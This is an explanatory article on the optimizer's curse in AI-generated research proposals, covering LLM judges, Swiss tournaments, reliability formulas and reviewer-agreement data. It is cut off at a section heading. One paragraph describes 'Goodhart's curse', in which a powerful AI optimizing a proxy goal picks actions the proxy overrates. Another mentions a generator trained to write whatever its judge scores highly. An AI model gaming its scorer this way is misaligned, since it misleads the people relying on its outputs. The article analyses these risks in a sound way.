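# The optimizer's curse when choosing among AI-generated research proposals

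## How AI systems generate and rank research proposals

When someone scores a set of options imperfectly and picks the one with the highest score, that option turns out, on average, to be worse than its score suggested. This statistical effect, called the optimizer's curse, occurs even if the scores are not too high overall. It now matters in research because large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write thousands of research proposals. A laboratory can carry out only a handful, so a person or an automated system has to choose among them.

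A research proposal is a plan for work that nobody has done yet, with a question, a method and a set of experiments. The model or person that writes the proposals is the generator, and each proposal in the pool is a candidate. The judge is whatever scores the candidates, which may be another model, a panel of experts or a laboratory test.

### From 4,000 ideas to a short list

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a Stanford study, documents the whole sequence in detail. It compares research ideas from a language model with ideas from working researchers. The study was limited to new methods of prompting (wording and ordering the instructions a language model receives), because such projects need little hardware and other people could later carry them out. The ideas covered seven set topics, including coding, mathematics, factual accuracy and safety.

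In the first step of the pipeline, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched a database for up to 120 papers on a topic and rated each one for relevance and interest. The same model then wrote 4,000 short "seed ideas" per topic. Its prompt included the titles of its earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them, and half of the time it also included ten of the papers. Si and colleagues expected only a small fraction of the ideas to be good, so they generated many and looked for the good ones afterwards.

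Most of the 4,000 ideas were repeats. A small program turned each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers discarded any idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. About 5% remained, or 200 per topic. Even that may overstate the number of distinct ideas, since "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" had a similarity of 0.77 and so counted as two.

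The model expanded each survivor into a full proposal with a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. One automatic check then rejected a proposal if any of the ten most relevant published papers was equivalent to it. Another rejected proposals that were inconsistent or needed more labour or hardware than a typical academic lab has. Together the checks removed only about 1% of proposals, so nearly all the selection happened in the ranking.

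To rank the proposals, Si and colleagues first tested several models as judges on 1,200 papers with known outcomes, all submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. The models were bad at predicting a paper's review score or acceptance directly, but better at comparing two papers. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, both formatted as proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Si and colleagues therefore used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written the proposals, to judge them.

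The judge compared the proposals in a Swiss tournament. In each round, proposals with similar numbers of wins are paired, and the judge gives a point to the better one in each pair. After five rounds, each proposal has a score between 0 and 5. About half of the undefeated proposals win again each round, so roughly six out of 200 finish with a score of 5.

To choose the number of tournament rounds, Si and colleagues tested one to six rounds on the ICLR papers and measured the gap in real review scores between the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked papers. They chose five rounds, which gave a gap of 1.73 points, while the other settings gave gaps between 0.56 and 1.30. Luck probably inflated the five-round result. Each gap was based on only twenty papers, and there is no obvious reason why a sixth round, which adds information, should reduce the gap to 1.30. Picking the best of six noisy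 results is a small example of the optimizer's curse, which also arises on a larger scale when the tournament is used to pick the best proposals.

The final list had 49 proposals, ranging from four each on bias and mathematics to eleven on factuality, in proportion to the topics that 49 human experts had chosen for their own ideas. These came from 28,000 seed ideas, of which about 1,400 were distinct. Si also selected a second list of 49 by hand from the same pool of generated proposals. Only 17 or 18 proposals were on both lists (the paper's text and its appendix differ by one), so changing the judge replaced nearly two thirds of the selection.

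Seventy-nine experts then reviewed the human ideas and both lists without knowing which was which. On a ten-point scale, they gave the ideas the model ranked highest 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, and rated the two sets about equal overall.

Later systems are more elaborate, but they still generate, rank and choose proposals. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared thirty-five research agents, which let a language model plan and use tools over many steps. Early agents wrote an idea in a single pass or kept revising one candidate. Many newer ones keep several candidates and develop the most promising, so a single run involves many choices.

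Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist directs a group of subordinate agents that repeatedly propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on such agents, recounts how the microbiologist José Penadés gave Co-Scientist a problem about the spread of antibiotic resistance that his team had worked on for most of a decade. Within two days it returned five explanations in order of priority, and the first matched the team's unpublished result. In another case, Co-Scientist picked three existing drugs to try against liver scarring, and two of them worked in tests on human liver cells. These results are impressive, but the developer selected them, and they don't show how often top-ranked hypotheses succeed in general.

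In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the AI system of that name, from the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse, to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed ten disease mechanisms to study, and an LLM judge ranked them by comparing them in pairs. For the top-ranked mechanism, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs, which were ranked the same way, and the researchers tested the first five in the laboratory. They tested ten more in a second round, after which the best performer was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. Robin's data-analysis agent calculated that ripasudil had increased the cell activity of interest 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. The drug helped in both analyses, but the estimated size of its effect depended heavily on who did the analysis.

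### Why choosing has become the scarce step

According to *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026), the field treats generating hypotheses as largely solved, in the sense that models reliably produce fluent and plausible ones. Deciding which of them are correct or promising is harder.

Builders of these systems hand the ranking to a model largely because human evaluation takes so long. In the Stanford study, a human expert took 5.5 hours on average to write one idea, and a reviewer took 32 minutes to assess one. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours implementing a single proposal and writing up the results. At those rates, one expert would need about 107 hours to review the 200 distinct proposals on one topic, roughly as long as it takes to carry out one of them. Carrying out all 1,400 proposals at 100 hours each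 would take 140,000 hours, or about seventy years of full-time work for one person.

Mathematics is partly an exception. A computer can check definitively whether a proof written in a formal language such as Lean is correct, so evaluation can be close to perfect. Researchers have to test a proposed drug or catalyst in a laboratory, and Google DeepMind points out that cell lines need time to grow no matter how many robots a laboratory owns.

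*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined records of how people use Google's Gemini models with a survey of scientists in the United States and Britain. The respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of this time back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 41% of 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, which leaves them more hypotheses to choose among. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

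Most respondents, however, did not report a growing backlog, and the survey recruited through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent users of AI. Mihai Codreanu, one of the survey's leaders, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many of the waiting hypotheses seemed worth considering, but this was a guess. The survey did not examine their quality, so it does not show whether the backlog calls for a better filter to remove weak ideas or more laboratories to test strong ones.

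Codreanu also expects AI to help choose among hypotheses, for instance by scoring their feasibility, novelty and expected value. Scientists already use ChatGPT informally both to generate ideas and to judge them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. When the scientists were exploring directions, they often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When they were working on a specific question, they typically brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

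### Scores, true values and errors

The five invented proposals below illustrate what a ranking can and cannot do. Their scores are on the same ten-point scale as their true values, unlike the points in a Swiss tournament.

| Proposal | Score | True value | Evaluator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 5.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| D | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| E | 3.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |

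The true value of a proposal is how good it would prove to be if someone carried it out and assessed the outcome without error. Nobody ever observes it exactly, because reviewers disagree even about finished projects, when they have results to look at. The evaluator error is the score minus the true value. Anyone who picks by score takes proposal A, which has a score of 7.0 but a true value of 5.5, although B is better. The overstatement is the evaluator error of the winning proposal, which here is 1.5.

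A judge is unbiased if its errors on each proposal would average zero over many fresh scorings. Five scores cannot establish that, but the errors in the table do add up to zero, as an unbiased judge's errors tend to do. An unbiased judge can still misscore individual proposals, and the judge in the table is off by at least half a point on four of the five. A judge that scored every proposal exactly one point too high would be biased but would still rank all five correctly.

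The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely numbers scatter. The squares of the judge's errors (2.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 2.25) average 1, and the square root of that average gives a standard deviation of one point. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for the true values, so the errors in this pool vary more than the quality does. Real scores combine both kinds of variation. In the Stanford study, the overall scores that reviewers gave the model's top picks had an average of 4.85 and a standard deviation of 1.70, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the variation came from differences between proposals and how much from differences between reviewers.

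Errors with many small independent causes tend to follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. About 68% of the values lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. If the errors of the judge in the table follow this curve, about one proposal in fifteen receives an error of +1.5 or more, as A did, or about thirteen in a pool of 200.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). Si and colleagues found that reviewers' overall scores closely tracked their scores for excitement, with a correlation of 0.85, but barely tracked their scores for feasibility, with a correlation of 0.10. For the five invented proposals, the correlation between score and true value is 0.58, so the ranking is informative, but the top-ranked proposal is not the most valuable one.

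In practice, a pipeline gives its user only the proposals' scores. If the top proposal out of 200 scores 7.0, the user has to decide whether to spend a hundred hours on it without knowing how much of that score reflects the proposal's quality and how much reflects the error that helped it rank first.

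## Why the highest score is too high on average

The term "optimizer's curse" comes from decision analysis, whose practitioners estimate the value of each option open to a company and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) coined the term and proved the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their paper opens with an executive whose analysts propose a promising investment. She finds no fault with the analysis, but she remembers that earlier recommendations turned out a little worse than forecast. Smith and Winkler concluded that she is right to be sceptical, although the analysts may have made no mistake.

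Richard Harrison and James March had described the effect in 1984. They used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between an option's actual value and the value the decision maker expected, so a disappointment is a negative surprise. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) recalls publishing a paper about the same bias with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler. The paper attracted three citations in almost twenty years, which Gelman attributes partly to its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

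### The proof

Suppose an unbiased judge scores a pool of candidates whose true values are fixed but unknown. Call the candidate with the highest score the winner, and the candidate with the highest true value the best. They may or may not be the same candidate. The proof takes three lines:

1. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's score, because it is the highest in the pool.
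2. The best candidate's score equals its true value on average, because the judge is unbiased.
3. The best candidate's true value is at least as high as the winner's, because it is the highest in the pool.

So the winner's average score is at least as high as the best candidate's true value, which is at least as high as the winner's average true value. Ben-Haim (2019) writes the same argument as two inequalities in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

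The proof allows for an average overstatement of zero, but this happens only if the judge's errors never cause another candidate to score higher than the best one. If they do so even occasionally, the average overstatement is positive.

The argument requires few other assumptions. The errors can be non-normal, correlated, or larger for some candidates than for others. The second line requires the judge to be unbiased only about the best candidate, not about the whole pool. If a judge systematically underrates the best work, perhaps because it is unconventional, that line may not hold, and the top score could then be accurate or too low.

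Errors that average zero can still bias the winning score upward. If the judge scored the whole pool a thousand times, with fresh errors each time, proposal A's errors would average about zero. But A would tend to come first in the rounds where its error was high, so its average error over the rounds it won would be positive. Someone who picks the top proposal sees its score only from a round it won. An unbiased judge's scores are right on average for any given proposal, but not necessarily for the proposals that receive a given score.

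### Three alternatives

The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The simplest case in Smith and Winkler's paper has three alternatives, each with a true value of zero. The analyst's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one. Since all the alternatives are worth the same, the analyst can't choose badly, and any score above zero is entirely error.

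The highest of the three scores will usually be positive, because it is negative only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. It averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the errors. If three proposals each deserve a 5 on a ten-point scale and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point, the top score will average 5.85. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two proposals, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

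Smith and Winkler noted that equal alternatives are in one sense the worst case, because even a perfect analysis could not tell them apart. They therefore also considered three alternatives with different true values, one at zero and the others a fixed distance above and below it, measured in standard deviations of the errors. As this distance grows, the analyst picks the best alternative more often and the disappointment shrinks.

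The figures Smith and Winkler originally printed for this case were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to their simulation in a correction to the paper. The table gives the original and corrected values for half of the separations they tried.

| Separation | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
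|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 2.6 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 97% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction matters because the printed figures made the curse look like a problem only for near-ties. At a separation of 1.0, they showed the disappointment falling to about a quarter of its original size, but the correct value is 0.54, nearly two thirds of the original size. Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the uncorrected figure.

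The last two columns show that a judge can usually choose correctly and still overestimate the value of its choices. At a separation of 1.0, the analyst finds the best alternative 73% of the time. A worse alternative wins only if its error exceeds the best alternative's by at least one standard deviation. When the best alternative wins, its error is more often positive than negative, because a negative error might have put it behind another alternative.

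All of these figures assume independent errors. Smith and Winkler pointed out that real estimates often share an ingredient, as when every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there. They gave an example with two equally good alternatives, each of which the analyst is equally likely to score too high or too low by a fixed amount, say one point. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the top score is half a point too high on average. If the errors always match, the top score is too high half the time and too low the other half, so the bias disappears. Errors that raise or lower every score equally don't contribute to the curse, because they don't affect which candidate is chosen.

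### The size of the overstatement under normal errors

Real pools have more than three candidates, and nobody knows how far apart their true values are, so it is more practical to describe a pool by how widely those values scatter. Suppose the true values are normally distributed around the pool's average with standard deviation s, and the judge's errors are independent of them and normally distributed with standard deviation e. The expected maximum, k, is the average of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and is about 2.51 when N is 100.

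Each score is a true value plus an error. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of s² + e² and a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The winner is the largest of N such scores, so on average it leads the pool average by:

k√(s² + e²)

The next step is to find how much of that lead is real. When s and e are equal, symmetry gives the answer. A proposal's true lead over the average and its error then have the same distribution, and the score is simply their sum, so on average each of them accounts for half. More generally, the real share of a lead is s²/(s² + e²). This is the reliability of the scores, the fraction of their variance that comes from true differences between candidates. Multiplying the winner's lead by the reliability gives its average true lead:

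k·s²/√(s² + e²)

The overstatement is the rest of the lead:

k·e²/√(s² + e²)

In a pool of 100 proposals where true quality and scoring error each have a standard deviation of one point, the reliability is 0.5. On average, the winner's score will be 3.55 points above the pool average. Half of that lead, 1.77 points, is real, and the other half is error. If the pool averages 5 on a ten-point scale, the winner will typically score 8.55 but have a true quality of 6.77, which is still much better than a typical proposal in the pool.

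The next table keeps the 100 proposals and their true values the same and changes only the accuracy of the judge.

| Error spread (e) | Reliability | Winner's lead in score | Winner's true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

As the judge gets worse, the winner's score goes up and its true value goes down. Doubling the error spread from 1 to 2 makes the overstatement about two and a half times as large. (On a real ten-point scale the scores in the last row would run into the ceiling, which would hide some of the effect.)

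*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of hiring panels, peer review and other systems of fallible judges, gives a formula for the overstatement that is easier to remember. The overstatement is the spread of the errors, times the expected maximum, times the square root of one minus the reliability. When the alternatives are equal, as in Smith and Winkler's example, the reliability is zero, so the overstatement for a pool of three is 0.85 times the error spread.

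Animal breeders used the same arithmetic long before decision analysts did. They breed from the animals with the best measurements, and the offspring keep only a fraction of their parents' lead over the herd. That fraction is the trait's heritability, which corresponds to reliability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) makes this connection and derives the formula for AI systems that repeatedly edit themselves and keep the best-scoring edits.

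Hu and Tang also tested this in experiments where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type or solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites. Such a loop scores them on a small set of questions and keeps the top one if it beats the current instructions. Hu and Tang also scored the rewrites on 600 questions that the loops had not used, which measured each one's accuracy to within about two percentage points. Nobody can measure the value of a research proposal that precisely, so these loops are an unusually good place to observe the curse directly.

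In one test, they picked the best rewrite in each round using part of the 600 questions, then measured its lead over the other rewrites again on the rest. When they used 16 questions to choose, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the model and task. The normal formula's estimate of this share was off by 0.064 on average. The estimate tended to be too high where a few rewrites were disastrously bad, since a normal distribution makes such outliers very unlikely. The formula's inputs came from the same data as the results, so the test checked the formula rather than forecasting new results.

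A second test came closer to a forecast. Hu and Tang estimated the spread of the rewrites' true effects in a separate pilot run, then used it to calculate how much the first change accepted in a loop would be overstated. With 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 percentage points, and the calculated figure was 9.0. With 64 questions the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. Individual results could be much further off. On a set of banking queries, the overstatement with 16 questions was 12.9 points and the calculated figure was 7.0, although only a handful of accepted changes went into that comparison. The formula seems to predict the typical size of the curse well, but not its size in any single pipeline.

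### Similar effects with other names

Several better-known effects overlap with the optimizer's curse, and writers often use their names interchangeably. Hu and Tang, for example, call the effect they measured a winner's curse.

The term "winner's curse" originally described auctions. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, published an analysis of competitive bidding in 1971, and oil leases became the standard example. Many companies estimate the value of one oil field, and the company with the highest estimate wins and tends to overpay. The field is worth the same to every bidder, so only the errors in their estimates determine who wins. Arbuzov calculates that, among ten bidders, one who knew the exact value would win only when the other nine all guessed too low, or about one time in 500. A research pipeline differs from an auction in that one judge may score many proposals,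 instead of many bidders valuing one item. Bidders can also protect themselves by bidding less than they think the field is worth, but choosing a research proposal doesn't involve a bid.

Regression to the mean is more general than the optimizer's curse. When a first measurement is extreme, whether high or low, a second one tends to be closer to the average, even if no one makes a choice. In the running example, the lowest of the 100 scores is 3.55 points below average, but the proposal that received it is only 1.77 points below average in true value. A laboratory that carried out its lowest-ranked proposals would find them better than their scores suggested. People experience only the other half of this pattern, the optimizer's curse, because they act on the top of a ranking and discard the bottom.

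Survivorship bias arises when people judge a whole group by the members that remain. The average past return of today's investment funds, for example, leaves out the funds that did badly and closed. *The Optimizer's Curse* treats the curse as an extreme case of this bias, in which only one candidate survives. An investor usually doesn't know how many funds have closed, but someone ranking proposals has all the losing scores and can use them to estimate how inflated the winning score is.

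Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four kinds. In the regressional kind, a measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. This is the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

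The other three kinds need something besides noise. In the extremal kind, selection favors unfamiliar cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal, as when a wind gauge may be wrong in winds stronger than it was built for. In the causal kind, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them more. In the adversarial kind, other people exploit the measure for their own purposes. A research pipeline could suffer from all of them, for example if developers trained a generator to write whatever its judge scores highly.

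Regressional Goodhart is milder than the other three kinds. With normal errors, the winner's true lead, k·s²/√(s² + e²), rises with k, so comparing more proposals still gives a better one on average, even as the overstatement grows. This can fail with heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Under the other kinds, optimizing the measure harder can leave the person using it worse off than before.

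Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined "Goodhart's curse" for a combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. Suppose that people give a powerful AI system a goal that closely approximates what they want. If the system searches a vast range of actions for the one that best meets this goal, it will tend to find actions that the stated goal overrates. Measuring the stated goal more precisely would not remove this error, because the error is in how the goal is defined. The chosen action might also be terrible by the real goal, not just less good than expected. The three-line proof shows only that the top score is too high on average, so the chosen action could still be very good.

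### Whether the top-scored candidate is still the best choice

The winner's inflated score hardly matters if the aim is to find a good proposal and no other proposal would have been a better choice. Gelman similarly writes that the curse results in an overly optimistic estimate, not in bad decisions.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two issues in A/B tests, where a company shows different versions of something to different customers and adopts the most successful one. The paper calls the true value lost by not choosing the best version "regret". The winning score overstates the chosen version's true value by the regret plus the amount by which that score exceeds the best version's true value.

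In the running example, the best of the 100 proposals has an average true lead of 2.51 points. The winner's score shows a lead of 3.55, which is 1.04 points higher. The winner's true lead is only 1.77, so choosing it instead of the best proposal loses about 0.73 points, which is the regret. The 1.04 and the 0.73 add up to the overstatement of 1.77. Replacing the winner's score with a corrected estimate would remove the overstatement, but the laboratory would still choose the same proposal and lose the 0.73 points. It would need a more accurate judge to reduce that loss.

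Correcting the scores would not change the choice, because every score in the example is equally reliable. The best estimate of each proposal's true value lies halfway between its score and the pool average. This adjustment is called shrinkage. It keeps the proposals in the same order, so the one with the highest score also has the highest estimate. For Berman and colleagues, too, the uncorrected averages were the right ones to use when the only goal was to pick the better of two versions. The objection is therefore correct when the candidates come from one pool and the judge scores them all with equal precision.

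Picking the proposal with the highest score fails when some scores are more precise than others. Suppose that true values in a pool average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and that a single reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 2. One reviewer gives proposal A an 8. Sixteen reviewers, working independently, give proposal B an average of 7. Averaging their scores divides the standard deviation of the error by four, so it is 0.5 for B's score.

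The reliability of A's score is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so only a fifth of its three-point lead is likely to be real, and the best estimate of its true value is 5.6. The reliability of B's score is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so four fifths of its two-point lead is likely to be real, which gives an estimate of 6.6. B is the better choice despite its lower score, and under these assumptions there is an 84% chance that its true value is higher than A's.

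A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011), a short introduction to the subject, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many it holds. The first label is 50, which is exact. Each of the other nine is the true number plus the difference between the rolls of two twenty-sided dice. These labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins. Anyone who chose the box with the highest label, 60, would get 15 coins fewer than the label indicated and five fewer than the first box held.

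The nine uncertain labels average less than 49, but five of them are above 50 because the dice produced some large errors. Uneven precision therefore inflates the winning score and also tends to bring the least precisely measured candidates to the top. If a judge is less accurate about unusual research proposals than about familiar ones, its short list will contain too many unusual proposals, even if it has no preference for them.

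Ranking proposals from different pools together causes a related problem. Suppose two proposals each score 7 with a reliability of 0.5, one from a generator whose proposals average 4 and the other from a generator whose proposals average 6. The best estimates of their true quality are 5.5 and 6.5, but they would tie in a ranking by raw score.

### Decisions that depend on the size of the score

Even when the top-scored proposal is the right one to pick, a laboratory still has to decide whether to carry out any proposal. Suppose a project is worth its cost only if its true value is at least 7. The winner in the running example scores 8.55, but its expected true value is only 6.77, so the best decision would be to do none of the projects and generate or review more proposals.

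A fixed bar can produce the same bias without any ranking. Hu and Tang give the example of a single candidate whose true value is one standard deviation of the judge's errors below the bar. It has about a 16% chance of passing anyway, and when it does, its score is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. A laboratory that considers one proposal at a time and funds those that score above 7 will therefore also find that its projects tend to be worse than their scores.

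Inflated scores also distort budgets. If a laboratory is willing to spend 50 hours for each point by which a proposal exceeds the average, the winner's score would justify about 177 hours of work, but its expected true value would justify only about 89. Berman and colleagues discuss a similar decision, in which a company with a well-tested product considers replacing it with a challenger. The company needs to know whether the improvement would cover the cost of switching, not only that the challenger is probably better.

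These losses don't cancel out over many decisions. The decision trees that Gelman, Rogard and Lu studied have several branches, and in each one the decision maker picks the option with the higher estimated payoff. Adding up the winning estimates gives too high a value for the whole tree, because the errors in every branch are in the same direction. If a laboratory picked one winner in each of seven topics, from pools like the one in the running example, its combined forecast would be about 12.4 points too high on average.

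Analysts often justify their work by its "value added", the estimated value of the option they recommend minus that of the option the client would otherwise have taken. *The Optimizer's Curse* points out that the same bias inflates this figure. In the running example, a laboratory might credit its judge with finding a proposal 3.55 points better than a random pick from the pool, when the real improvement is 1.77 points.

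Comparing top scores can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose two laboratories have equally good pools of 100 proposals and each announces its top score. The first laboratory's judge has an error spread of 2, and the second's has an error spread of 0.5. By the figures in the earlier table, the first winner would appear to lead by 5.61 points and the second by only 2.80. The first laboratory would seem to have the better proposal, but its winner's true lead would be about half that of the other. A held-out evaluation, meaning a fresh assessment that played no part in the choice, would avoid this. The Stanford study's expert reviews were held-out evaluations, so the experts' scores for the model's top picks don't contain the errors that put those proposals at the top of the model's ranking.

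In a Swiss tournament like the one in that study, the top score is even weaker evidence of quality, because about as many proposals finish undefeated in a terrible pool as in an excellent one. The same number would finish undefeated if the judge flipped a coin for every comparison.

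## How much error there is in judging research proposals

The size of the overstatement depends on the spread of true quality in the pool, s, and the spread of the judge's errors, e. Researchers can't observe either directly, but they can estimate how the two compare by having several people score the same proposals and measuring how well the scores agree.

### Estimating reliability without knowing true values

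Reliability, r = s²/(s² + e²), is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true value. It is also the share of the winner's lead that is real, on average. The earlier symmetry argument showed this only for equal s and e, but it holds in general. When a straight line is used to predict true values from scores, its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. Each score is a true value plus an independent error, so the covariance is s² and the variance is s² + e². The slope is therefore r, so on average that share of any proposal's lead is real. This includes the winner's lead, because the scores alone determine which proposal wins, and knowing that it won adds no further information.

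We can estimate r from two judges' scores without knowing the true values. If the judges are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their scores have only the true values in common, so the covariance is again s² and the correlation is r. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, about 30% of a top-scored proposal's lead should be real.

Reliability depends on the pool of proposals as well as the judge. When s and e are both one point, r is 0.5. If an earlier filter has removed most of the bad proposals and reduced s to half a point, the same judge's reliability falls to 0.2.

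Averaging several judges' scores raises reliability. If n judges each have reliability r and their errors are independent, their average score has a reliability of nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), by the Spearman–Brown formula. For four judges with a reliability of 0.3, this gives 0.63.

### What counts as error

People give the same proposal different scores for several reasons, not all of which produce an optimizer's curse. The simplest is random error, as when a reviewer is tired or misreads a paragraph and would give a different score on another day.

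Asking the same judge again won't expose a lasting bias, because the bias affects the scores each time. If it raises every score equally, its only effect is that too many proposals pass a fixed bar. If the judge overrates only some proposals, for instance because it prefers model-written text, those proposals will take too many of the top places on the list.

Drift is a change in a judge's standards over time. It matters most when a ranking mixes scores from different dates.

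Reviewers may also want different things from research. If one values importance and another values novelty, they may rank two proposals differently without either making a mistake. A laboratory that cares about importance could still be disappointed by the second reviewer's favorite, and to avoid this it would need a reviewer who shares its priorities rather than more careful reviewing.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how consistently scientists rate the same idea. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to each rate six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, taken from a recent paper in the researcher's field. About three weeks later, the researchers rated a different set of AI-generated ideas and the same human-written one, without having been told that an idea would be repeated.

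The test-retest reliability of the overall scores was about 0.59 to 0.74, with the lower figure from the full sample. On the ten-point scale, a single rating had a typical error of about 1.6 points. A person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed.

The paper's evidence for random error is stronger than its evidence for drift, despite its title. The average score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight the participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

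The reliability of a ranking based on one person's scores is probably lower than these figures. Each participant re-rated a different idea, so someone who gives every idea high marks would raise the measured reliability without telling good ideas from bad ones. A rater's lasting biases also raise it.

Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM judge to match the first ratings, then used it to choose new ideas from the same pools. Participants scored the new selection 0.29 points higher than the first. After subtracting each person's change on the one idea they rated in both rounds, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the gains from tuning were temporary, but the interval includes a useful improvement, and one repeated idea per person is a noisy measure of drift in scoring.

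### How well conference reviewers agree

Machine-learning conferences have the best data on how well reviewers agree. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 43 of them (25.9%). When the organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23.0%.

These disagreement rates make the committees look more consistent than they were, because both committees rejected most papers. In 2021 each accepted about 23%, so they would have disagreed on only 35% of papers if they had chosen at random. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

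Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used the 2021 result to estimate the reliability of a single reviewer. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one reviewer's reliability was about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers per paper, or 0.32 if it had three. The original report doesn't give the number of reviewers, but public records suggest four. Huang also estimated reliabilities of 0.38 to 0.58 for ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Those estimates use scores from after the reviewers' discussions, and when Huang checked the method against the NeurIPS experiment, it overstated the consistency of four-person committees.

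First-round reviews, which reviewers write before any discussion, agree less. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimated that the correlation between two such reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for ICLR 2023 to 0.19 for ICLR 2027. Between 2023 and 2025, the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among reviews of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. Reviewers were about as consistent as before, so the first part of the decline seems to have happened because papers became harder to tell apart, not because of careless reviewing.

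Discussion makes reviewers agree more without necessarily making them more accurate. For ICLR 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues found that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 afterwards. But in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers separately, the correlation between the committees' average scores hardly changed after discussion, going from 0.575 to 0.586. Testing whether discussion removes error requires comparing the revised scores with those of people who didn't take part in it.

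All of these reviewers were reading finished papers with results. Someone judging a proposal has less to go on.

### Judges that approve too much

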